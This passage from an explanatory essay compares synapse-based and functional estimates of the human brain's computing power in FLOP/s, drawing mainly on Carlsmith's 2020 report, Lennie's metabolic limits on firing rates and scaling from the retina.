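# Do functional and synapse-based estimates of the brain's computing power agree?

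## Two ways to estimate the computation a brain's work requires

Comparing a brain with a computer requires an estimate of how much arithmetic a machine would need to do the same work. Attempts go back at least to 1958, when the mathematician John von Neumann assumed about 14 digital impressions per second for each of 10^10 nerve cells and estimated a total of roughly 10^11 bits per second. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) lists that figure along with many later ones, most of which use one of two methods. Synapse-based estimates count the signals that pass between brain cells and assign a small amount of arithmetic to each. Functional estimates start from a machine that already does the work of some part of the brain, then scale up the computation it uses to cover the whole brain. Writers on the subject often place the results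 of both methods between about 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. Whether that overlap amounts to agreement depends on what each method measures.

### Neurons, spikes and FLOP/s

The human brain contains somewhat under 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the cell's output fibre. The fibre's branches end at synapses, junctions with other neurons. An average neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so the whole brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15.

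A spike that reaches a synapse can trigger the release of chemicals, which cross a narrow gap and move the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. Modellers usually represent the expected size of this effect with a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse". Synapse-based estimates count these events, and a neuron produces thousands of them each time it fires.

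Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers held in a form like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. In 2020 a V100, a graphics chip for data centres, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, a project costing about $1 billion, performed 4×10^17 FLOP/s. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s spans four orders of magnitude, a factor of ten thousand.

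Carlsmith assumes only that enough FLOPs could perform the same tasks as the brain, whether or not neurons do arithmetic. A machine also needs memory and has to move data to the right place in time, which FLOP/s does not measure. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synaptic weights, so he regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith sets such problems aside by assuming that every resource other than FLOP/s is adequate, so a computer rated at 10^15 FLOP/s might still fail to run a model that needs 10^15 FLOP/s.

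### One sum for each method

A synapse-based estimate multiplies three numbers: how many synapses there are, how often a spike arrives at each, and how many operations each arrival costs. In round figures:

10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10^14 FLOP/s

The figure of one FLOP comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which an arriving spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, then at Google DeepMind, thought this was a reasonable low estimate. His own best guess, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, was 10 to 100 FLOPs, because a real synapse's response may depend on its recent activity and the ions and other chemicals around it. Using his range in the same calculation gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

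Carlsmith calls this approach the mechanistic method, a term that also covers far more detailed models of the brain's biology. Counting spikes through synapses is the most common form of the method.

A functional estimate needs no count of synapses. Suppose that a machine using 10^10 FLOP/s does the work of one ten-thousandth of the brain. Ten thousand such machines would cover all of it:

10^10 FLOP/s × 10,000 = 10^14 FLOP/s

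The figure of 10^10 FLOP/s is realistic. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his study, starts from a neural network that uses about 10^9 FLOP to label one picture. People can recognise roughly ten images per second, and at that rate the network uses 10^10 FLOP/s.

The 10,000 is much less certain. It is a scaling factor, and its size depends on how one measures a region's share of the brain. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, holds about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass. If a machine did everything the cerebellum does, one would multiply its computation by 1.25 to estimate the whole brain's using neurons, or by 10 using mass. The factor also depends on how much of the region's work the machine does. A network that labels photographs does something that the visual cortex, the brain's main region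 for sight, also does, but nobody knows how much of the visual cortex's work that is. Marblestone thought it far from obvious that recognising objects is even the right description of the region's job.

Both calculations give 10^14 only because their inputs are convenient round numbers. If each synapse received a spike every ten seconds, the synapse-based result would fall to 10^13. The functional result would also fall to 10^13 if the machine did the work of a thousandth of the brain. Published estimates use a range for every input, so the synapse-based figure runs from 10^13 to 10^17.

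The two kinds of estimate also rest on different guesses. A synapse-based estimate covers the whole brain, but nobody has built a working brain out of one-FLOP synapses, so it is unclear whether that arithmetic would reproduce what a brain does. A functional estimate starts from a machine that is known to do a task, but we have to guess how much of a brain's work that task represents.

### Enough, least possible, and "equivalent"

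"The computation needed to match a brain" can mean at least three things, and an estimate of one is easy to mistake for an estimate of another.

Carlsmith tries to estimate an amount of computation that would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. By a task he means turning certain inputs into certain outputs. One example is reading a description of a hard software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. Another is taking at most a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*, about as well as an average reviewer would. His definition leaves out whether the machine would be conscious.

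The minimum possible budget is the smallest amount of computation with which any program could perform those tasks. Carlsmith illustrates the difference between the two budgets with someone who wants to build a bridge across a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists. If it is brick, the builder can count the bricks, and if it is steel, the builder can work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, the builder may learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but one existing bridge does not show the fewest bricks that would be enough.

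The gap could be large. Carlsmith illustrates this by treating the V100 chip as if it were a brain that nobody understood. The chip has about 2×10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock ticks a second. An investigator who counted one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate 2×10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the 10^14 the chip actually performs. Not understanding the brain can also produce an error in the other direction, because a model that leaves out something essential will not do the brain's work however much computation it uses. One of Carlsmith's advisers, the computer scientist Paul Christiano, expected the brain to perform at least some tasks in a nearly optimal way while using most of its resources. If he is right, the computation the brain uses is closer to the minimum its work requires than the chip example suggests.

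The remaining quantity is the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain. Most people use this phrase, but Carlsmith thinks it is ill-defined. It is like asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Bricks can make a bridge, but the question has no answer until the person asking says what they want to know.

He tries several ways of making it precise. If "equivalent" means the least computation that would perform the same tasks, it is the minimum again, which studying one brain does not reveal. If the machine must also work the way the brain does, the answer depends enormously on how close the likeness has to be. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a collection of published estimates, gives 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for three levels of detail at which one might emulate a brain. The same page has a figure below 10^15 FLOP/s from the researcher Eric Drexler, who compared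 narrow AI systems with the brain's performance on similar tasks. These figures need not conflict, because they estimate different quantities.

The question can also be read as how much computation the first human-built system to match the brain will use. Carlsmith thinks this version is the most useful for forecasting, but the answer depends as much on how AI research goes as on the brain. Counting the brain's own "operations" is also problematic, because ion channels open and close far more often than spikes cross synapses, and counting only one of these needs a justification.

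Carlsmith also applies a test that Christiano suggested. A good definition of the brain's FLOP/s, applied to an ordinary computer, should give the FLOP/s that the computer performs. A definition based on simulating the lowest level of detail fails this test, as the V100 shows. The definition that does best is the FLOP/s sufficient for any useful task that a perfectly skilled programmer could get the machine to perform. It correctly gives 10^14 for a V100. Applying it to a brain requires first deciding what counts as programming. Teaching the brain through speech and books seems to qualify, but adjusting its synapses one by one looks more like building a different brain.

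Later papers still use the word "equivalent". *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) sets one "brain-equivalent" at 10^16 FLOP/s, though only as a unit of reference, and acknowledges that the underlying question "has no canonical answer". *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research group Epoch AI, cites Carlsmith as estimating that the brain "does the equivalent of" 10^15 FLOP/s, a claim he expressly declined to make.

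Unlike two measurements of a single true value, two estimates of a sufficient amount of computation can differ a thousandfold and both be correct. If 10^14 FLOP/s is enough, then 10^17 FLOP/s is enough too.

### How Carlsmith made his estimates

Carlsmith's report is the fullest comparison of the methods. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The project grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser there, that resembled both the synapse-based and the functional method. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists but also some physicists and computer scientists, and published notes from many of the conversations with the experts' approval.

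He compared the two methods above with two others. One is based on an energy limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain can perform at most roughly 7×10^21 erasures per second. The other, which he discussed more briefly, considers what the speed at which the brain moves information might imply about how much it computes. He gave most of his attention to the mechanistic method and trusted it most.

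He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and he gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. He called the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and asked readers to hold them "lightly". His training is in philosophy, the experts he consulted were not a representative sample, and he suspected that the way he found them favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

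The science behind these estimates is also thin. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet at the time of the report nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Marblestone thought the difficulty of finding the right settings for a simulation was enough to explain this failure, so he did not take it as a sign of hidden computation inside the worm's neurons. He also thought it very unlikely that many neuroscientists would ever agree on a FLOP/s figure for the brain. Some think any such figure is premature because current data do not constrain what neurons might be doing.

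### Running a system and training it

Forecasters still want an estimate of the brain's computing power because it turns part of a question about AI into a question about hardware. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who made some of the best-known early forecasts, asked when computers would match the brain's power, though both recognised that hardware achieves nothing without the right software. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, assumes how much computation it takes to run a mind and uses that figure to estimate how many such minds the world's future chips could support. These figures are all for running a system, but machine learning produces its software by training, which means running a system repeatedly while adjusting it. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Similarly,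 the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) covers what it takes to run a brain emulation but not what it takes to fit one to data. The computation needed to run a system is measured as a rate, while training compute is a total. A system that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a year performs about 3×10^22 FLOP. For training an AI that could automate every task, *GATE* takes a central figure of 10^36.5 FLOP from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, about a hundred trillion times more. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s can still shift the forecast date of advanced AI, because the more computation a system needs to run, the more it needs to run millions of times in training.

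## How the synapse-based range is built

Carlsmith arrives at a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s by putting a range in place of each round number in the synapse sum. He uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second at each, and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike:

Low end: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

High end: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

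The range spans four orders of magnitude. Two come from the amount of computation assigned to each spike, one from the number of synapses, and one from the firing rate. The estimate also includes the computation needed to determine whether a neuron fires, given its inputs, and the computation needed for learning.

### Counting synapses and spikes

Synapses are hard to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, too small to resolve without an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) gives figures for a rough check of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. It uses an area of 190,000 square millimetres, a thickness of 2.5 millimetres and a density of 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which multiply to about 3×10^14 synapses. The lowest and highest areas and densities it cites give 2.4×10^14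 to 5×10^14. The count for the neocortex alone therefore falls in the lower half of Carlsmith's range. The cerebellum has far more neurons than the neocortex, but most of them are granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses each.

Firing rates are hard to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but most recordings in living animals show rates between 0.01 and 10 times per second. Even these rates are probably too high on average, because an experimenter lowering an electrode into the brain notices the cells that are firing and misses the quiet ones. In 2005, Shoham and colleagues discussed an estimate that more than 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

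Lennie avoided this problem by estimating how many spikes the cortex's energy supply can support. Cells use a molecule called ATP for energy. From measurements of glucose use, he calculated that the human neocortex consumes 3.4×10^21 molecules of ATP per minute. About half of this powers the pumps that push sodium and potassium ions back across cell membranes. Most of that half, 1.3×10^21 molecules, keeps resting cells charged, which leaves about 3.9×10^20 per minute for spikes. The pumps use about 2.2×10^9 molecules for each spike. Dividing the energy available for spikes by the energy used per spike, and then by 1.9×10^10 cortical neurons, gives 0.16 spikes per second per neuron.

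The result is sensitive to error because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. If the pumps used 40% of the cortex's energy, the rate would fall to 0.02 spikes per second, and at 60% it would rise to 0.30. Lennie thought that no single source of uncertainty would have a large effect, which seems optimistic given the fall to 0.02. But the argument rules out high rates much more reliably than it fixes the true one. When he combined several values that all lowered the energy needed per spike, the rate still reached only 0.94. On his best estimates, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would make the cortex use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

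AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) also concludes from Lennie's work that cortical neurons probably don't average much more than one spike per second. Carlsmith gives this kind of evidence the most weight, although the experts he spoke to tended to use 1 to 10 spikes per second. A rate of 10 would raise the high end of his range to 10^18 FLOP/s, but Lennie's estimate would have to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

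The synapse count and the firing rate also constrain each other. A spike uses more than half its energy at the synapses it reaches, so for a given energy supply, a brain with more synapses per neuron can sustain fewer spikes. Lennie's figures for both imply about 5×10^13 spikes through synapses per second in the neocortex, or 3×10^14 at his higher rate. Carlsmith's upper figure of 10^15 combines the largest synapse count with the highest firing rate, and he acknowledges that the brain may not have enough energy for both.

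### What one spike costs

The low figure of one FLOP covers a single addition. Artificial neural networks multiply each weight by an input before adding, which takes two operations, but a spike either happens or doesn't, so no multiplication is needed. The addition also doesn't need to be very precise. Most estimates of how finely a synapse's strength can vary come to a few bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

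In real synapses, a spike often arrives and releases no neurotransmitter, apparently at random. Carlsmith thinks imitating this randomness would take little computation, since a program only has to draw from a simple probability distribution. Most neural network models leave it out. The computational neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways.

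Modeling the timing of inputs could take more computation. Channels at a synapse stay open for a while, so the flow of ions through them rises and then decays, and two inputs may trigger a spike only if their effects overlap. In a 2010 estimate, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar treated each synapse as a filter that turns a brief spike into a response lasting about 20 milliseconds, and counted 40 FLOP for calculating that response. He added one FLOP for applying the synaptic weight and at least ten for learning. Using roughly 50 FLOP per spike, 2.4×10^14 synapses and five spikes per second, he estimated a lower bound of 6×10^16 FLOP/s.

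Carlsmith wasn't sure exactly what calculation Sarpeshkar had in mind, so he set his high figure at 100 FLOP, enough to cover those 40 and leave room for anything he had missed. Two of his experts, Marblestone and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, thought models could summarise conductances fairly easily or ignore them. Nobody has derived the figure of 100 from biology, so the upper two orders of magnitude are a safety margin.

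### Firing decisions and learning

Carlsmith counts computation for synapses only when spikes arrive, roughly once per second or less, while most neuron models recalculate the cell's state a thousand or more times per second. This higher frequency roughly cancels out the fact that there are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that the computation needed to decide when neurons fire would be "in the noise", which would be right if a program did equally frequent work for neurons and synapses.

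Carlsmith multiplies the computation each of several neuron models requires by 10^11 neurons. The lowest figure comes from a rule that many artificial networks use, which passes on a neuron's total input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Applying it every 10 milliseconds takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain. A spiking model by Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's ion channels, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond. That is about 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron and 10^17 for the brain. Carlsmith thinks this model includes more detail than the brain's tasks require, and he uses it as his high end.

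The computation needed also depends on how often a program has to run the model. Christiano suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over many time steps and then working out all its spikes for that period together. Sarpeshkar counted one millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model each time a neuron fired. At one spike per second, this would reduce the brain's total from 10^17 to about 10^14.

We know much less about whether simple neuron models are accurate enough than about how much computation they need. In a 2012 review, Naud and Gerstner found that some simplified models could predict 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. In those experiments, though, researchers injected current into the cell body, bypassing the branches (dendrites) where most inputs arrive. Nobody can yet record all of a neuron's inputs at once in a living brain,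 so it is hard to test a model on what the neuron normally receives. It is also unclear how much a good score shows, since, as Carlsmith points out, someone could predict the volume and turn-taking of a conversation quite well without being able to produce a sentence.

For learning, he allows anywhere from less than 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run them. A more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, and might multiply the compute by 2 to 30. Slower changes should add little. Over two weeks, adult mice in one study lost and grew only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the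 small bumps where many synapses sit. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued for a different baseline, because the brain might also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber synapses.

Carlsmith adds nothing to his estimate for the brain's other signals, and he has fairly good reasons for leaving some of them out. Releasing one packet of neuropeptides, a class of slow chemical messenger, can take about 400 spikes, and a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. He is less sure about gap junctions, which let current flow directly between cells. If a program had to update every gap junction each millisecond, gap junctions would need to be about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses to avoid dominating the total.

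Carlsmith estimates that synaptic transmission, firing decisions and learning each take about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Adding them gives a total three times as large, but he considers that much precision misleading. He says he didn't analyse the three independently. He began with one FLOP per spike and noticed that 10 to 100 times more would cover most of the other models he was considering, so the match between the three ranges isn't extra evidence for any of them.

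### The same formula in other hands

Earlier authors used the same multiplication and got totals from about 10^12 to 10^17, in various units. Four examples show why the totals differ: estimates by computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), chip designer Carver Mead (1990), philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) and physicist Max Tegmark (2017).

| Author | Synapses | Spikes per second at each | Units of work per spike | Published total per second |
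|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 |
| Mead | 10^16 | 10 | 1 "complex operation" | 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5×10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 10^17 |
| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10^15 |

Mead's inputs multiply to 10^17, so either one of them or his total is wrong. Merkle and Tegmark differ only in the firing rate they assume. If Bostrom had used one spike per second, his total would have been about 10^15 instead of 10^17. Lennie's energy argument is strong evidence against the higher rates, since at 100 spikes per second the cortex would consume 79 times its normal energy. Merkle also estimated the rate of synaptic events from the energy needed to send a spike a given distance, and got about 2×10^15 per second, a fifth of his other figure.

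The formula is still in use. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, counting spikes alone gives the low end of a hundredfold range. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) applies the formula to a fruit fly, with 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 spikes per second, and gets 10^9 FLOP/s. It then multiplies by 1.2 million to allow for computation inside neurons, which gives 1.2×10^15 FLOP/s. That factor is also the number of FLOP/s needed for one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. Carlsmith counts the FLOP/s for such a model once per neuron and adds them to the synaptic total. Doing the same for the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons would give less than 2×10^11 FLOP/s, so the choice between multiplying and adding can change the estimate more than any of the biological inputs.

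### Updating every synapse on a clock

Carlsmith's totals stay low because he counts computation at a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Many brain simulations instead advance in fixed time steps and recalculate every synapse at each step, even if nothing has happened there. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Even at one FLOP per update, the low end of that range matches the top of Carlsmith's. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives 0.1 milliseconds as a typical step, which would make these figures ten times higher.

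A program can avoid most of this work if synapses are as simple as the one-FLOP model implies, because a synapse with a fixed weight has no effect between spikes and needs no calculation then. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues built a large cortical simulation in 2009 that updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that such event-driven methods reduce the computation an emulation needs by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, because most of that computation is for synapses. The saving can shrink in densely connected networks with a lot of spiking, where keeping track of events also takes a lot of computation.

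If a synapse's internal chemistry keeps changing between spikes in ways that affect what the brain does, a program can't skip those periods unless it has a shortcut for working out what happened in them. The choice between 10^14 and 10^17 therefore depends on both biology and programming.

Later work hasn't settled how much of this detail matters. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cites an earlier range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for the human brain. It makes its own calculations for a model with very simple neurons and for one that divides each neuron into five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments and lets synapses change over short periods. Neither model includes long-term changes to synapses, so even the more complex emulation couldn't form new memories. The estimates suggest that the largest AI computing clusters of the time could run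 a human brain this way. Lu and colleagues had already used 14,000 graphics chips to run a simplified model at human scale.

### One neuron, seven layers

The best-known case for a much larger estimate comes from an attempt to imitate a single neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from the fifth layer of the cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict the simulated cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the currents from one type of receptor, NMDA, from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

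Carlsmith estimates that the seven-layer network does about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond of the neuron's activity. This is 2×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2×10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons with one network each. If a brain requires that much computation, his high end of 10^17 FLOP/s is too low by a factor of 20,000.

Scaling up like this assumes that every neuron needs as much computation as a large cortical cell, but about half are small cerebellar granule cells. Using only Lennie's 1.9×10^10 cortical neurons gives 4×10^20, which is still very large. A more serious problem is that the network's size reflects how hard the task is for this type of network, which may have little to do with how much computation the neuron performs. For example, predicting a hurricane can take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't be used to do a supercomputer's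 work. Beniaguev and colleagues described their network as an upper bound and expected that a smaller one might be enough.

Spieler and colleagues later matched the same simulated cell with a much smaller model, the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, which has slowly fading internal memories. It has fewer than 10,000 trainable parameters, while the earlier network had millions. If each parameter requires two FLOP per millisecond, the model needs at most 2×10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 2×10^18 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. This rough figure is a thousand times lower than the original one and about 20 times above Carlsmith's high end. Both models imitate a simulation, and nobody knows how accurately that simulation represents a living cell.

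Dario Amodei offered a more general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and passes the sum through one non-linear function that takes 10 FLOP, it uses 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply such a function before the cell body combines their results, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branching points than inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold.

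This works well for a model that recalculates all its inputs at every step, but less well when a program counts only spikes. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets an average of one spike per millisecond. Adding that spike takes one FLOP, while recalculating 100 branches every millisecond takes about 1,000. The recalculation therefore requires about 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron and 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, which Carlsmith's high figure for firing decisions already covers.

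Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test: teaching a real pyramidal neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figures, but Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could manage it.

### Fewer variables than neurons

The range could also be too high. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity reliably, where a digital computer needs only one stored number. The neuroscientist Markus Meister made this point to Carlsmith. Recordings from living brains give it some support. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that about ten variables are enough to describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons.

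If ten variables could replace 1,000 neurons and the computation required fell in proportion, Carlsmith's low end would drop from 10^13 to 10^11 FLOP/s. This is only an illustration, because even if a few variables describe what a group of neurons is doing, calculating what it will do next could still take a lot of computation. The patterns researchers see also come from animals doing simple tasks, and neural activity might vary in more ways during complex ones. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a model based on populations of neurons was 10^15 FLOP/s, well inside the usual range. Carlsmith thought the possible reduction in computation was large enough that, with more time, he would have investigated it first.

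### Where experts place the burden of proof

Carlsmith noticed that experts' answers depended a good deal on their default assumptions. Some start with simple models that have worked and want evidence before adding detail, while others assume the complexity of living cells matters unless there is evidence that it can be left out.

Zador belongs to the first group. He thinks that something like an integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, captures what matters for the brain's information processing. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation with Professor Anthony Zador September 12 2019* (2019), he distinguishes replicating intelligence from studying disease and designing drugs, where biological detail is crucial. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, has used similarly simple neurons in models that recognise numbers and predict sequences. Two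 other experts appealed to evolution, arguing that early neurons probably did something very basic and that human neurons don't look radically different from those of simple animals.

Stephen Larson, who works on the simulated-worm project OpenWorm, thought such simple neurons were unlikely to be enough and preferred to plan around the most conservative estimate until the question was settled. De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, and that many standard simplifications are habits of the field without a solid scientific basis. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas said that active dendrites could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude more computation than simple summation. Eve Marder, who studies the roughly 30 neurons that control rhythms in a crab's stomach, warned that models reproduce the rhythms well, but most can't reproduce the smooth transitions between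 modes of operation.

In *Is the mind a program?*, which discusses whether a simulation could reproduce a brain's conscious experience, EuanMcLean (2024) argued that with so many mechanisms that might matter, at least one probably does. Seth Herd, who had spent 23 years in computational neuroscience, replied that most of the brain's other machinery supports or regulates the signals between neurons, and that active dendrites are like a few extra layers of simple neurons. Another commenter, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, pointed out that a mechanism can matter and still take little compute to simulate.

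Carlsmith argued that the possible reasons for a higher figure are correlated. If synapses do sophisticated computation that no simpler model can reproduce, dendrites probably do too, and if one simplification holds up, others become more likely to. He found the arguments for smaller compute budgets more persuasive overall, but noted that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary. Several of the experts he consulted admitted that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, depend partly on gut feeling and on the tradition in which a researcher trained.

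## How the functional ranges are built

Functional estimates for the whole brain range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Each one divides a machine's computing power by the share of the brain it supposedly replaces, but the machines do very different tasks, and most of the shares are guesses.

Carlsmith built one range from image classifiers and others from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. For the retina, he used the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate from *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) and the computation required by two neural networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) and Batty and colleagues (2017) trained to predict the retina's signals. Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, compares AI systems with the brain's work in vision, speech and translation. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 figures cover hearing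 and the cerebellum.

| Part of the brain | Machine | Cost per second | Scaling factor | Whole brain, per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Moravec's robot-vision programs | 10^9 calculations | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina | Maheswaranathan's spike-predicting network | 10^13 FLOP | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Retina | Batty's spike-predicting network | 10^14 FLOP | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^17 to 10^20 |
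| Visual cortex | Image classifier, with Carlsmith's corrections | 10^11 to 10^13 FLOP | 10^2 to 3×10^4 | 10^13 to 3×10^17 |
| Visual cortex | Image classifier, as Drexler used it | 10^10 FLOP | 10^3 | 10^13 |
| Hearing and language areas | Speech recogniser (Drexler) | 10^9 FLOP | 10^3 | 10^12 |
| Language areas | Translation system (Drexler) | 10^11 FLOP | 10^2 | 10^13 |
| Auditory cortex | Sound-localising program (Kurzweil) | 10^11 calculations | 10^3 | 10^14 |
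| 10^4 neurons of the cerebellum | Simulation (Kurzweil) | 10^8 calculations | 10^7 | 10^15 |

### Scaling up the retina

The retina sends its output to the brain through about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each cell reports on one patch of the image. Moravec treated every report as the detection of an edge or a movement, which took his robot-vision programs about 100 instructions. He allowed ten detections per second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames:

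10^6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 detections per second = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec multiplied his figure for the retina by 100,000, because the brain is about 100,000 times as large, and got 10^14. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he had scaled by neuron count in the 1980s and got 10^13, then switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The switch raised his total tenfold, although his figure for the retina hadn't changed.

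Carlsmith compared five ways of scaling from the retina to the whole brain. Neuron count gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, depending on whether one includes the retina's roughly 100 million light receptors. Energy use gives about 4,000. Mass and volume give 4,000 to 100,000, partly because published weights for the retina range from 0.02 to 0.4 grams. Synapse count gives 100,000 to a million, but this relies on a figure of a billion retinal synapses, and he couldn't establish where that figure came from. The choice of measure can therefore change any retina-based estimate by three orders of magnitude.

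Anders Sandberg, who has written on brain emulation, objected to Moravec's use of volume because retinal and brain tissue have different structures and constraints. He preferred neuron count. Moravec replied that evolution can make neurons smaller without changing the total energy and materials required, so the number of cells isn't a reliable guide either. Neither volume nor neuron count measures how much computation a cell or a cubic millimetre of tissue performs.

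Moravec's 10^9 also leaves out much of what the retina does. The retina can anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus is missing, adjust to different light levels and suppress vision while the eyes jump. Including these functions would raise the estimate. But Moravec argued that vision is so important that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, in which case scaling up from the retina would overstate the brain's total.

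Experts on the retina were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from it to the whole brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister was sympathetic to using this method to estimate the most computing power that a simulation of the brain could require. He says there is nothing particularly simple about the retina, which probably has a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. But the retina probably learns less than other circuits, and its signals travel almost entirely in one direction, while the cortex has far more connections and a lot of feedback.

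### Networks that predict the retina's signals

Moravec wanted only a program that did the retina's job, but later models are designed to reproduce the retina's actual output, which takes much more computation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, to predict the firing of ganglion cells in salamander retinas as they responded to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the cells' responses at above 0.7. The same retina's responses to repeated showings correlate at about 0.8, so the model had little room to improve on this test.

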